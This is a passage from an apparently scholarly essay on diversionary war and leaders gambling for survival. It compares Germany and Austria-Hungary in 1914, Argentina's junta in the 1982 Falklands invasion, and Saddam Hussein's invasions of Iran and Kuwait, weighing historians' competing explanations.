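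This motive is plausible because German elites had privileges to lose, and a victory would have strengthened the institutions that protected them. Goemans and Fey ascribe a similar motive to the same elite in the winter of 1916–17. But that motive arose from more than two years of war, so it is poor evidence of what Germany's rulers wanted in July 1914.

The timing does not favour the domestic explanation either. The Social Democrats were already the largest party when Germany discouraged its ally from fighting in the winter of 1912–13, and just as strong in June 1914, when Bethmann refused to provoke a war. Fear of Russia faces some of the same difficulty, since German generals had been calling for an early war for years. But it has the advantage of implying a deadline, because every year of Russian military growth made delay more dangerous. The generals could cite this growth when they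 pressed the politicians.

The murder at Sarajevo also gave Berlin a crisis in which it could count on its ally, since Austria-Hungary was certain to take part in a war that began over Serbia. Germany had not been sure of Austria-Hungary's support in the earlier quarrels over Morocco. It needed that commitment, and the ministers in Vienna needed a promise from Germany before they could risk fighting Russia. These needs explain the choice of July 1914 better than socialism does.

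None of this rules out domestic motives. A politician may cite Russia in a meeting because it is a more respectable reason than fear of his own workers, and some conservatives may have welcomed the effects of a victory both abroad and at home. But the preventive motive appears directly in the reasoning of the people who gave the blank cheque, while the domestic one requires more inference. Bethmann was also willing to accept a peaceful success, which fits badly with a plan that depended on war to unify the country but is consistent with a general wish to increase the government's prestige.

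German leaders seriously misjudged the odds. They hoped that Britain would stay neutral, although Moltke expected it to intervene. Bethmann tried to restrain the ministers in Vienna only when it became clear that Britain would join, and meanwhile Germany's generals were encouraging their Austro-Hungarian colleagues to move quickly. Bethmann may have believed that he could choose later between a diplomatic victory and a war. After Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, that choice also depended on several other governments.

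### The end of both dynasties

Franz Joseph died in 1916, before the war that his ministers had started to keep the monarchy together destroyed it. Beller titles his account of these years "Self-Destruction." The monarchy became increasingly dependent on Germany, which overrode its interests and refused its requests for a compromise peace. By 1918 its leaders had staked everything on a German victory. According to Sked, Bridge considers that choice fatal because it drove the nationalities to seek independence instead of federal reform and led the Allies to support them.

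This gives some support to Sked's view that the nationalities were less dangerous in 1914 than ministers feared. Many were willing to live in a reformed monarchy until the war made that option look hopeless. This does not prove that the monarchy would have survived in peace, since a later Balkan war might have come on worse terms, as Andrian-Werburg expected. But before the war the monarchy still had time and several possible remedies, and defeat took both away. The state therefore had a great deal left to lose in 1914, so the idea of truncated punishment fits the case badly.

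The war brought down both dynasties, which had been firmly in power when they entered it. In November 1918 Franz Joseph's successor, Karl, gave up his part in government, and Austria-Hungary broke up, with its lands forming separate states or going to its neighbours. Wilhelm lost his throne the same month and fled to the Netherlands, but Germany survived as a republic.

Some of the men who had taken the decision outlived the state they had tried to save. Berchtold settled in the Swiss canton of Bern, where he began collecting material for his memoirs five years after the July Crisis. Hoyos, who felt personally responsible for the war, tried to reassure him that it had been inevitable. Berchtold needed little reassurance, because he believed for the rest of his life that the monarchy had had to act in 1914 to prevent a catastrophe.

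## Argentina's junta and the Falklands in 1982

On 2 April 1982 Argentine troops landed on the Falkland Islands, a British colony in the South Atlantic that Argentina claims as the Malvinas. Britain sent a fleet, and the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June. Argentina's military government faced a narrower danger at home than the one Berchtold and Stürgkh had described in 1914. If it fell, the officers who had run it might go to prison, but nobody expected the country to break up.

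Argentina's government seems to have decided to invade the Falklands more because of a deal among officers than out of fear of protests, though political scientists often cite the invasion as the standard case of diversionary war. The public rallied to the government for a few weeks, but the government had made its decision months earlier.

### What the officers had to fear

The armed forces seized power in March 1976. The commanders of the army, navy and air force formed a junta that chose the president and could dismiss him, so he had more immediate reason to fear his fellow officers than the voters. In December 1981 the junta dismissed General Roberto Viola after less than nine months as president, and Leopoldo Galtieri, the army's commander, took over on the 22nd.

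Argentina's economy was in crisis. In April 1982, *Time* magazine put inflation at about 130%, the worst in the world, and unemployment at about 13%, the highest since the Second World War (quoted in Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen, 2001, *The Origins of the South Atlantic War*). The main political parties had formed an alliance in 1981 to press for elections.

Elections threatened the junta's officers more than they threaten most governments. In their campaign against left-wing guerrillas, the armed forces had kidnapped at least 7,840 people, and perhaps as many as 30,000, and tortured them in secret detention centres. Argentines called those who never came back the disappeared. By 1979 the guerrillas had lost and the officers had begun to quarrel, but fear of retribution still united them.

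This complicates the distinction between regular and forcible removal, because these men could lose power through regular means and still be put on trial. That risk gave them a reason to stay in office that an ordinary unpopular government lacks.

Scholars disagree about how soon the junta expected to lose power. Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen argue that terror had made organised opposition so difficult that the junta could survive being disliked. Relative to population, more than three hundred times as many people died or disappeared in Argentina as under Brazil's military regime. Gerardo Munck, whose work they cite, disagrees and points to several general strikes as signs of real pressure. Both may be right, since a government can be safe from a revolt this year and still have no good plan for eventually leaving power.

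### The bargain with the navy

The navy had wanted to take the islands for years. Admiral Jorge Anaya later testified that he had drawn up a plan in 1977 and that his predecessor as the navy's commander, Emilio Massera, had proposed it to the junta in 1978. The army and the air force voted against it.

By the end of 1981 Anaya sat on the junta, and Galtieri needed his support to become president. Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino (2019), in *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?*, follow recent historical work in concluding that Galtieri accepted the invasion plan in exchange for that support. The three rear admirals who commanded the marines, the naval air arm and the fleet confirmed that the decision was made in late December.

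In December Anaya also asked Vice-Admiral Juan José Lombardo to prepare the operation. The junta made its formal decision on 5 or 6 January 1982, depending on the account. According to Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen, the junta would invade if talks with Britain in February produced nothing. Lombardo then joined a general and an air force brigadier in a working party, which first met in mid-January. The air force played only a very small part at this stage, according to *The Year of the Malvinas*.

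The planners first scheduled the landing for July and later brought it forward to 15 May. Either date would have suited Argentina much better than the actual date, 2 April, because the southern winter would have hampered a British fleet and Britain had announced that it would cut its forces later in the year.

A dispute over scrap metal upset this timetable. In March a party of Argentine workers landed on South Georgia, a British island far to the east of the Falklands, to dismantle an old whaling station, and they raised the Argentine flag. Historians still disagree about whether the navy arranged this as a provocation. Britain objected, and the junta suspected that British warships were heading for the South Atlantic. A surprise landing might be impossible if they arrived first, so the junta brought the invasion forward, and the force sailed on 28 March.

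Two days later the trade unions held a large demonstration against the government in Buenos Aires, and the police put it down violently. The landing followed three days after that. The ships were already at sea when the protest took place, though the order of events gave rise to the popular story that the junta invaded because of it.

### Whether they expected Britain to fight

Many accounts hold that the junta invaded because it thought Britain would merely protest. Britain had been giving up its empire for decades and had seemed uninterested in the islands. On 2 March Galtieri told General Mario Menéndez, his choice for governor, that the invading force would stay only until November or December. On 26 March he told his foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, that Argentina would never fight Britain. McClure (2004) writes in *The Falklands War* that the junta did not expect a full-scale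 counter-invasion.

Schenoni and colleagues reject this explanation. They use files, released in 2012, from the Rattenbach Commission, a government inquiry that questioned the commanders and hundreds of other officials under oath within a year of the war. The files contain at least six intelligence reports from 1979 to 1981 that warned of a sizeable British response. On 23 March, a staff document listed six possible British reactions, only one of which was to do nothing. No official who testified claimed to have thought Argentina could defeat Britain. Anaya said that "we could never win a war against Great Britain."

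These records show that the junta had been warned of a British response, but they are less convincing about what it believed. Staff officers routinely list what an enemy could do, and their commanders may still expect the mildest item on the list. Anaya's statement also fits the opposite reading, since a man who considered a war with Britain unwinnable and ordered a landing anyway may well have assumed there would be no war. After the defeat, the commanders had some reason to say they had only meant to occupy the islands and negotiate.

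The junta most likely thought Britain might attack and hoped to avoid this by negotiating while it held the islands. It planned to occupy them for a while and use the occupation to make Britain accept Argentine sovereignty.

The junta's odds were also better than the result suggests. Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen count 216 Argentine aircraft in the campaign against Britain's 55, and 12,150 ground troops against 9,500. Just before the landing, the British defence secretary, John Nott, passed on his ministry's view that Britain could not retake the islands once it lost them. Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen conclude that either side could have won. That slightly overstates Argentina's chances, because many of its soldiers were poorly trained conscripts, but the invasion was not hopeless.

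### Diversion, rivalry or the islands themselves

Levy and Vakili (1992), in *Diversionary Action by Authoritarian Regimes*, argue that the invasion had more to do with rivalries inside the military than with a wish to distract the population. Their definition of diversionary action, as quoted by E-International Relations, covers any use of force abroad by which leaders advance their own political interests at home. A dictator's most important supporters may be other officers, so a war can be diversionary in this sense even if he cares little about public opinion.

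This argument is plausible because nearly all the officers wanted the islands, even though they disagreed about the economy and about when, if ever, to hand power back to civilians. An attack could give Galtieri a success that the other services would share, and it allowed him to repay Anaya. The deal of December 1981 is the best evidence for the argument because it links the invasion directly to the choice of president.

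Fravel (2010), in *The Limits of Diversion*, challenged the whole diversionary explanation. He chose Argentina's invasion and Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus because the theory should explain both easily, so if it fails there, it probably does worse elsewhere. He found surprisingly little support for it in either case. In his view, the timing and records of the Argentine decision point to a foreign policy motive, the wish to recover the islands once diplomacy had failed.

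The chronology rules out the demonstration of 30 March as the cause of the invasion. Schenoni and colleagues place the decision at least two months before conditions at home got worse, in the quiet weeks before the summer holidays. That somewhat oversimplifies the timing, since the economic crisis had begun well before Galtieri took office and had helped to bring down Viola. Still, the planned date, five or six months after the decision, is hard to reconcile with an invasion meant to calm the public.

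The change of date is stronger evidence. The junta moved the landing from May to April because of British ships, giving up the protection of winter weather. A government mainly concerned with the unions would have had little reason to link its timetable to events in South Georgia. Fravel's explanation easily accounts for the change. Levy and Vakili's does not, but the change is still compatible with it, because officers who had agreed on an invasion for their own reasons would also have wanted to land before the British arrived.

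Schenoni and colleagues also stress that nobody had prepared a propaganda campaign. The economy minister heard of the landing on the morning it happened, and the interior minister learned of it a few hours ahead, when he went to see Galtieri about the trade unions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the landing depended on surprise and the junta had good reason not to tell its own ministers. The junta also had little need to promote a cause that Argentine schools had taught for decades.

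Oakes (2006), in *Diversionary War and Argentina's Invasion of the Falkland Islands*, offers a different version of the diversionary argument, in which a government may turn to war because it can neither reform nor repress, rather than because it expects a large rally in public support. The junta could certainly afford few reforms, but it could still repress. Its police had just broken up the demonstration of 30 March, and it had destroyed an armed insurgency a few years earlier.

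The foreign policy explanation is also incomplete, because it doesn't explain the timing. Argentina had wanted the islands for about a century and a half, and the navy had a plan in 1977, so Fravel's motive has to be combined with something that changed between 1978, when the junta voted the plan down, and the end of 1981. Talks with Britain had stalled under Margaret Thatcher's government, and the 150th anniversary of British rule was approaching. Both were reasons for impatience, but neither forced the junta to act in 1982, and Argentina could have waited for the British cuts. Galtieri's debt to the navy better explains why the army changed its vote.

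Schenoni and colleagues instead propose a psychological explanation based on prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments. The theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and take greater risks to recover what they think they have lost. Argentina's economy fell from eighth-largest in the world in 1960 to 22nd in 1980, and its officers had learned to see the islands as stolen land. In their account, this sense of loss made a small group cut off from outside advice more likely to accept a bad gamble.

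The theory helps to explain why officers cared so much about islands of little practical value. It explains the decision to invade less well, because the men who rejected the invasion in 1978 had grown up with the same grievance. Yet in December of that year they sent a fleet to seize islands that Chile controlled near Cape Horn, and only a storm and then the Pope's offer to mediate prevented a war. The junta was fairly popular at the time, which is good evidence that Argentine officers did not need unrest at home to risk a war.

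The evidence is therefore strongest for a combination of motives. The navy had a foreign policy aim, which was to take the islands, while Galtieri wanted power at home as president. The suspected arrival of British ships determined the date of the invasion. Galtieri was not gambling for survival, because he agreed to the invasion to gain office at a time when nobody was about to remove him from power.

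Turkey's invasion of Cyprus raises fewer difficulties of this kind. On 15 July 1974, officers backed by Greece's military government overthrew the president of Cyprus, and Nikos Sampson, a Greek nationalist, replaced him. The Turkish prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, flew to London to propose joint action with Britain, which was also a guarantor of the island's constitution. Turkey invaded on 20 July, and the Greek government that had started the crisis collapsed on 23 July. Kazamias, in *The 1974 Coup and the Turkish Invasion*, considers the coup an ideal pretext for an invasion that Turkey had long planned, while a commentary published by the National Security Archive emphasises concern for the safety of Turkish Cypriots. The two accounts differ over Turkey's sincerity, but both tie the timing of the invasion to events in Cyprus.

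### The month in which the junta could have withdrawn

The landing succeeded within hours, and the crowds that had protested against the junta came out to cheer the invasion. Saúl Ubaldini, a union leader jailed after the demonstration, offered to lead a union delegation to the new governor's inauguration. Even the Mothers of the Plaza de Mayo, who had been demanding the return of their disappeared children, joined the celebrations.

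The junta then had almost a month to change course before serious fighting began. President Ronald Reagan had warned Galtieri by telephone on 1 April that Britain would respond with force. The British fleet received its orders on 3 April. Over the following weeks Argentina rejected at least four proposals for a settlement, including one from US Secretary of State Alexander Haig. On 10 April Galtieri told a crowd from the palace balcony that if the British wanted to come, Argentina would give them battle. British aircraft bombed the airfield at Port Stanley on 1 May, and a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano* the next day.

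Haig and Thatcher believed that the junta had trapped itself by stirring up so much enthusiasm. Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen doubt it. They cite a speech of 14 April in which Lombardo told his sailors that Argentina would have to give something up to reach an agreement, and they think the junta could have benefited from that willingness to compromise. One admiral's impromptu remarks are weak evidence for this, and they concede that a withdrawal would have seriously damaged the junta politically, though perhaps not fatally.

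In April, Galtieri was in a position like that of the executive in Downs and Rocke's model, who keeps fighting because he would lose his job if he stopped. He had not been in that position in December. A retreat after the balcony speech would probably have forced him from office, whereas a long defence might still have produced a compromise. The other commanders had less at stake. As Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen point out, they could have expected a withdrawal to end Galtieri's career without ending the junta.

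The services also fought as if each were protecting itself. The navy kept its ships in port after losing the *Belgrano*, the air force flew from the mainland, and the army left its mountain troops at home. Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen argue that each service wanted to preserve its most valuable forces. Schenoni and colleagues, however, argue that the mountain troops stayed home because planners feared a war with Chile as well.

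### What defeat cost the officers

The war killed about 650 Argentines and 255 British servicemen. Galtieri's fellow generals removed him on 17 June, three days after the surrender. The army then chose a retired general, Reynaldo Bignone, as president without the consent of the navy and the air force, which left the junta for several months in protest. In a secret appraisal that November, the army concluded that Galtieri and his staff had led the country into a war it could not win. Montgomery reported this to his superiors at the US State Department in *Argentine Secret Report Criticizes the Army's Conduct of Falklands War* (1982).

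Military rule lasted another year and a half. The officers granted themselves an amnesty shortly before the October 1983 elections. Congress annulled it after the new president, Raúl Alfonsín, took office that December. In 1985 a civilian court tried nine former commanders for kidnapping, torture and murder. It sentenced Massera and the junta's first president, Jorge Videla, to life in prison and gave three others shorter terms.

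The same court acquitted Galtieri, Anaya and the air force commander, Basilio Lami Dozo, for lack of evidence. They went to prison instead for negligence in the war. A military tribunal convicted them in 1986, and an appeal court later set all three sentences at twelve years. President Carlos Menem pardoned them in 1989.

Defeat therefore probably left the officers worse off than peace would have. Without the war, the three men who ordered the invasion would not have been convicted for losing it. Whether the other officers were worse off depends on how military rule would otherwise have ended. According to research on democratic transitions cited by Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen, the regime would probably have survived longer without the defeat. Brazil's officers passed an amnesty years before they gave up power, and Uruguay's negotiated their departure and avoided trial for a long time.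 Argentina's had killed far more people, so they might not have obtained the same terms, but defeat deprived them of most of their bargaining power.

Truncated punishment fits the junta poorly. Galtieri had been president for only two weeks when the junta made its decision, and he was in no immediate danger. Even a favourable estimate gave Argentina no more than an even chance of winning if Britain fought. The invasion made sense for him only if he thought Britain probably would not fight.

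In 2002 a judge ordered Galtieri's arrest over the kidnapping and killing of left-wing militants around 1980. He died under house arrest in January 2003.

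## Saddam Hussein's wars of 1980 and 1990

Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in July 1979, invaded Iran in September 1980 and Kuwait in August 1990. Before each war he came to believe that foreign governments were trying to bring him down by causing trouble inside Iraq, and he thought that an attack abroad could remove the source of that trouble. The Argentine officers of 1982 had also feared their own countrymen, but they did not think Britain was behind the opposition, so beating Britain could not remove its source.

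A ruler who faces a rebellion with foreign support can crush the rebels, offer their sponsor concessions to drop them, or attack the sponsor. Saddam had seen concessions work. In the early 1970s the shah of Iran armed Kurdish rebels in northern Iraq. In 1975 Saddam, then vice-president, signed the Algiers Agreement, which moved the border to the middle of the Shatt al-Arab, Iraq's main river route to the Persian Gulf. In return the shah abandoned the Kurds, and their revolt soon collapsed. A deal like this requires a sponsor who wants something the ruler can safely concede, and not simply the ruler's removal. The ruler must also trust the sponsor to keep the deal, because a government can send money and weapons across a border in secret.

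Gause (2002), in *Iraq's Decisions to Go to War, 1980 and 1990*, attributes both wars to Saddam's fear of subversion. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Devil Made Him Do It* summarizes his view as being that Saddam mainly wanted to counter what he saw as foreign efforts to undermine his power at home. Gause thinks the usual explanation, that Saddam saw easy targets, cannot account for the timing. For example, Iraq had long claimed Kuwait and been far stronger, so neither fact explains why it attacked in 1990.

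Rulers around the Gulf have particular reason to worry about subversion. Gause points out in *The International Relations of the Persian Gulf* that Arab, Kurdish, Sunni and Shia identities all cross the region's borders, so an ambitious leader can threaten a neighbour by appealing directly to the neighbour's subjects as well as by military force.

### Khomeini's appeal to the Iraqi Shia

Most Iraqis were Shia Muslims, but Sunni Arabs held most of the power in Saddam's secular nationalist Baath Party. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the Shia cleric who led Iran's revolution, had spent much of his exile in the Iraqi shrine city of Najaf, where he taught that clerics should govern. Iraq expelled him on 4 October 1978 at the shah's request, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica. Four months later he returned to Iran and took power. He presented his revolution as a model for all Muslims and had a personal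 grudge against Saddam.

The Iranian revolution showed Iraqi Shia that a religious movement could defeat a heavily armed secular ruler. In June 1979 Muhammad Baqir al-Sadr, a leading cleric in Najaf, declared his support for the revolution, and protests broke out when the government arrested him. On 1 April 1980 Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, survived a grenade attack in Baghdad by members of Dawa, a Shia Islamist party. Many people believed Dawa was allied with Iran, according to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, but that is not evidence that Iran ordered the attack.

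The government had just made membership of Dawa punishable by death. Within days of the attack it executed Sadr and his sister. It also drove tens of thousands of Shia across the border, claiming they were really Iranians. Khomeini called on Iraq's people and army to overthrow the Baath.

By the summer, repression had badly weakened Dawa inside Iraq. This counts against the view that fear of a revolt caused the war, because Saddam attacked when the immediate danger may already have been passing. But he had reason to expect the danger to return, because Khomeini would go on appealing to the Shia for as long as he ruled Iran, and Shia conscripts made up much of Iraq's army.

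### Whether the attack on Iran was defensive

Saddam renounced the Algiers Agreement on 17 September 1980 and invaded Iran five days later. Iraqi aircraft tried to destroy Iran's air force on the ground, as Israel had destroyed Egypt's in 1967. Meanwhile, the army advanced into Khuzestan, an oil-rich province with a large Arab minority. Saddam expected the war to last weeks. On 28 September the UN Security Council called on both countries to stop fighting, and Iraq offered to negotiate if Iran first accepted its demands, including a mutual guarantee of non-interference.

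Nelson (2018) explains in *Revolution and War* that scholars usually think Saddam invaded Iran either for geopolitical gain while conditions favoured him or to stop it from spreading revolution to Iraq.

The historians Lawrence Freedman and Efraim Karsh favour the defensive explanation. Iraq mostly avoided competing with Iran during the 1970s because it knew Iran had more people and a stronger strategic position. Gause's argument about timing also supports it. Iran's internal troubles began as early as 1977, but Iraq supported the shah instead of exploiting them. It still did not attack in 1979, when the new government was purging the shah's officers. It attacked only after Iranian leaders had repeatedly encouraged Iraqis to revolt and Iraq's Shia had shown serious discontent.

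This is a good argument against the claim that Saddam would attack whenever Iran looked weak, but it doesn't rule out a more careful version of the opportunist explanation. Iran's position kept getting worse after the shah fell. In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy, and Iran lost its main supplier of weapons and spare parts as a result. In July 1980 the government uncovered a coup plot in the armed forces and arrested many airmen it would soon need. Saddam had been president only since July 1979, and an invasion takes months to prepare. September 1980 was therefore a sensible time for an opportunist to invade, too.

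Saddam also had a good deal to gain. Victory over Iran could give Iraq the whole Shatt al-Arab and perhaps some of Khuzestan's oil. Egypt had lost its leading place among the Arab states by making peace with Israel in 1979, and Saddam wanted that place for Iraq. His ambitions extended beyond Iran. FPRI's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011) concludes that he wanted nuclear weapons for offensive as well as defensive purposes, because he hoped to change the balance with Israel.

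Pipes, in *A Border Adrift*, accepts that fear of a Shia rebellion worsened relations between Iraq and Iran but thinks it hardly affected the decision to attack. This understates the role of that fear. Five months before the attack, Saddam's government had executed a prominent cleric and expelled tens of thousands of Shia, so it was plainly worried about them. Saddam had also accepted the Algiers border as long as the shah kept his side of the bargain, so the border alone does not explain why he attacked in 1980.

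Saddam's plan for a short war with limited gains fits either motive, whether he wanted to frighten Khomeini into leaving Iraq alone or to take a river and some oil. He probably wanted a war because he feared subversion, and he thought he could win it easily because Iran was weak. If so, he was not gambling for survival in the strict sense, because he expected neither to fall from power if he kept the peace nor to lose the war.

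### Eight years of war with Iran

Iraqi troops took the port of Khorramshahr in the autumn of 1980 and got little further. The invasion gave Iranians a reason to unite behind Khomeini. According to Gause, Saddam had expected Khuzestan's Arabs to help his army, but they did not rise up. By the summer of 1982 Iran had recovered most of its territory, and Saddam withdrew his remaining invasion force and offered peace. Khomeini demanded Saddam's removal and carried the war into Iraq. He made much the same mistake as Saddam by expecting the Iraqi Shia to rally to him, when most of them fought for Iraq.

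The invasion had made Saddam's position much more dangerous. In the summer of 1980 he faced hostile broadcasts and a small underground party that his police could manage. Two years later an Iranian army was trying to reach Basra, Iraq's second city, and Iran's government would not make peace while he ruled. His interests and Iraq's now conflicted openly, since Iraqis might have shortened the war by getting rid of him. They did not, and the war ended in August 1988 with the border roughly where it had been. The two countries had lost hundreds of thousands of people.

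### Debt, soldiers and plots after 1988

Iraq came out of the war with Iran owing an estimated $80 billion, according to *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (Chardell, 2023). The paper's breakdown adds up to slightly less, with $26 billion of external debt and $40–50 billion of "debts in kind" to Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states. Oil earned Iraq $13.3 billion in 1989, about half of the prewar $26 billion, so the $80 billion debt equaled six years of oil income at the 1989 level. Even with a higher export quota and better prices, Iraq could expect only about $1 billion more in 1992.

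The army was a further problem. Iraq, a country of about 17 million people, had roughly a million men under arms. It could hardly afford to keep paying them, but the economy had few jobs for them if they went home. In 1989 returning soldiers clashed with Egyptian labourers who had filled their jobs during the war. That autumn the American ambassador, April Glaspie, asked why Iraq still needed such a large army. Saddam heard of her question, and it made him suspicious of her government.

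Several accounts also describe plots by officers to kill or overthrow Saddam between late 1988 and January 1990, when his security services reportedly arrested officers from the Jubur, a large Sunni tribe with many men in the Republican Guard, his elite force. Much of this comes from exiles and later memoirs, and the details vary. But Saddam had reason to watch his officers closely, because he had just ended a long war without winning it and could not easily pay or dismiss his soldiers.

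*Hope, Not a Policy* traces the Kuwait war to Saddam's efforts to stay in power and maintain Iraq's regional status after the war with Iran. Freij puts more weight on Saddam's view of himself as a leader of the Gulf and the wider Arab world. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a ruler who had told his people they were defending all Arabs would have found it humiliating to beg his neighbours for money, and humiliation could be dangerous for him at home.

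### The design that Saddam saw against him

Saddam had not always expected trouble from Washington. Chardell finds that at the beginning of 1989 he and some of his advisers hoped the new American president, George H. W. Bush, would be more pragmatic than Ronald Reagan. In September, Iraq's leaders still disagreed about American intentions. Saddam's half-brother Barzan warned that the Americans wanted to control the region and that Israel might attack. Another half-brother, Sabawi, who ran the general intelligence service, replied that America had no interest in making an enemy of Iraq as long as Iraq left American vital interests alone.

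The collapse of communism helped settle the argument. Saddam predicted that Soviet decline would leave the United States dominant for about five years, until Japan and Europe restored a balance. He thought the Americans would be tempted in the meantime to seize control of the Gulf's oil, on which their future competitors depended, and that Iraq was the strongest state in their way. In December 1989, as Romanians overthrew the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, he recalled his ambassadors from the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe, China and other communist states to discuss what might follow. The newspaper editor Saad al-Bazzaz warned the meeting that Israel would try to spread the same crisis of legitimacy to the Arab world.

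Two months later, an Arabic editorial on the Voice of America, the US government's foreign broadcaster, seemed to prove him right. It listed Iraq among the countries that secret police still controlled and said the 1990s should belong to the people instead of dictators. Glaspie assured the Iraqis that her government was not calling for a revolt, but Saddam took the broadcast as official incitement against him.

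He fitted other events into the same pattern. Washington had held back $500 million in agricultural credits, mainly because investigators were looking into unauthorized loans to Iraq by an Italian bank, but officials in Baghdad blamed Zionist pressure. Iraq received warnings that Israel was about to bomb its weapons plants, as Israel had bombed the Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. Kuwait was pumping more oil than its OPEC quota allowed, which kept prices down and deprived Iraq of income. Saddam concluded that the Kuwaiti royal family was helping the Americans to weaken Iraq before an Israeli strike.

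Kuwait had commercial reasons for favoring low oil prices. Its government thought that cheap oil would encourage people to use more of it and discourage the search for substitutes. History News Network's *30 Years Later* adds that Kuwait owned three European refineries and 6,500 service stations, which benefited from low prices. Saddam does not seem to have given these explanations much weight.

His suspicions did have some basis. Israel had bombed his reactor, and the Reagan administration had secretly sold weapons to Iran during the war while telling Iraq that it was on Iraq's side. After that, he could reasonably doubt American assurances, but he had much less reason to believe that Kuwait, Israel and the United States were carrying out a single plan.

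### From the demand for money to the invasion

In January 1990 Iraq asked the emir of Kuwait to cancel its $8 billion debt and give it another $10 billion for reconstruction. The emir refused. The next month, at a closed meeting with three other Arab leaders, Saddam said that he needed $30 billion from the Gulf states and would know how to take it if they did not give it. On 2 April he announced that Iraq had advanced chemical weapons and would "make fire eat half of Israel" if Israel attacked. Most observers that spring thought that if Iraq went to war, it would be with Israel.

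Saddam discussed Kuwait with his closest advisers on 27 June. Gause reports that Bazzaz dates the first meetings about an invasion to mid-June. The planners prepared two versions of the invasion. In the smaller one, Iraq would take the islands of Warba and Bubiyan at the head of the Gulf and advance no more than 30 to 50 kilometres into Kuwait. In the larger one, it would take the whole country. The smaller plan was the more likely choice until late July, when Saddam decided that holding all of Kuwait would give him more leverage to deter the United States and Israel.

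Diplomacy continued while Iraqi troops moved to the border. On 10–11 July Kuwait promised to respect its quota, but a few days later its oil minister said it would pump as much as it liked from October. Iraq publicly accused Kuwait of stealing $2.4 billion of oil from a border field. When Saddam summoned Glaspie on 25 July, she told him that Washington took no position on the dispute. American officials had already told Iraq this several times that month, so her statement was hardly the green light to invade that critics later called it. A final round of talks in Saudi Arabia failed on 1 August. Just before midnight, Saddam and a few colleagues decided to remove the Kuwaiti royal family, and the invasion began within hours.

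Lawson, in *Rethinking the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait*, finds the invasion out of proportion to Iraq's complaints and a very inefficient way to change Kuwait's oil policy. Saddam's fear of a conspiracy makes the invasion easier to understand. If he thought Kuwait's rulers were working to destroy him, he could not have relied on their promise to pump less oil. The commitment problem would then have been as serious as the one he had faced with Khomeini, although this time he had largely imagined the hostile intent.

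Chardell argues that this fear contributed more to the invasion than a wish for Kuwait's wealth did. He is persuasive about the fear, but he separates it too sharply from the money. The plot Saddam described worked through the price of oil, and Saddam took it seriously because Iraq was nearly bankrupt. Seizing Kuwait would cancel a debt and bring in new revenue whether or not the plot was real. Wafiq al-Samarrai, then deputy head of military intelligence, later wrote that fear of an Israeli strike helped move the battle to Kuwait and that the invasion was also a way out of the economic crisis.

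Waiting should have helped Saddam, and this is the strongest evidence that he felt he could not wait. He expected American dominance to fade within five years, and Gause notes that he might also have had a small nuclear arsenal within a year or two. A ruler who wanted only to expand would have done better to postpone the attack. Saddam later told the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat that he would have chosen a different time if he could. Debt gave him some reason to hurry, but it had been crushing since 1988, and he could have stopped some of his expensive weapons projects. He seems to have feared that his regime would not last long enough to benefit from waiting.

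Saddam saw a danger to himself and his regime, but nobody was threatening to abolish Iraq. Khomeini wanted the country to have an Islamic government, and even the American plot, as Saddam described it, was meant to weaken Iraq and bring down the Baath. Saddam did not distinguish between the regime and the country, and told his advisers in the early 1980s that the whole Arab nation would fall if Iraq fell.

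### How far to trust the records and the captive

Historians know much more about these decisions than about most dictators' wars, because Saddam taped many of his private meetings and American troops captured a huge quantity of Iraqi files and recordings in 2003. But Iran Times (2014) points out that Iran's secret documents on the war of 1980–88 remain closed, so it is hard to say how much the Iranian government helped Iraqi rebels.

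The recordings are good evidence that Saddam meant what he said in public about his enemies. According to Ynetnews's account of the records, he first blamed Israel for early attacks on Iraq in the war with Iran. A scholar who reviewed research on the same archive for H-Diplo/ISSF agreed that Saddam saw the United States as a threat throughout his rule and did not believe it had given him permission to invade Kuwait.

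If Saddam always felt threatened, however, the threat alone cannot explain why he attacked in 1990. Gause rejects Iraq's strength and its old claims as explanations because they were constant, and the same objection could apply to Saddam's suspicions. Chardell's evidence from 1989 largely answers this objection. It shows that Iraq's leaders were hopeful in the spring, divided in September and alarmed by the winter, so their fear seems to have grown before the invasion.

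The captured files are weaker evidence that anyone was actually plotting. Samarrai doubted the warnings of an Israeli attack from Saddam's office but was afraid to contradict them. In May 1990 his own directorate produced a detailed report that an attack was imminent. Chardell treats this as corroboration, but officers afraid to question the president's fears may simply have repeated them. Cutler, in *Captured Documents*, describes Saddam as having little real contact with the outside world and a one-way relationship with his advisers. He could have grown more certain of a plot each time his subordinates confirmed what he had told them. The English translations of many records are also poor, and researchers often lack the Arabic originals.

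In 2004, after his capture, Saddam told an American interrogator that everything bad that had happened to Iraq was because of Israel. He plausibly believed this, since he had said similar things in private for decades. His explanation for invading Kuwait deserves more caution. George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned him, later said that Saddam described an insult by Kuwait's emir to Iraqi women as the final provocation. The remark may have angered him if the emir made it. But Saddam was awaiting trial and thinking about his place in history, which gave him reason to cite wounded honour rather than the less flattering motives of debt or fear.

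Other later accounts have the same problem. Aziz said that Iraq could "either take the initiative and strike, or gradually get eaten up," which is what a minister would want people to believe after a disastrous invasion. Testimony from a prisoner or former minister is most useful where it matches a private record from before the war, as Aziz's broadly does. Without such a record, it shows little more than how the speaker wanted to justify himself.

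### Defeat in Kuwait and survival in Baghdad

The United States assembled a large coalition and began bombing Iraq on 17 January 1991. Saddam still refused to withdraw because, Gause argues, he did not believe that withdrawal would end the conspiracy against him. If he expected his enemies to keep trying to overthrow him after he gave up Kuwait, retreat would have humiliated him without making him safe. This is closer to truncated punishment than anything in his decision to invade Iran, although he may also have hoped that the coalition would tire of the war.

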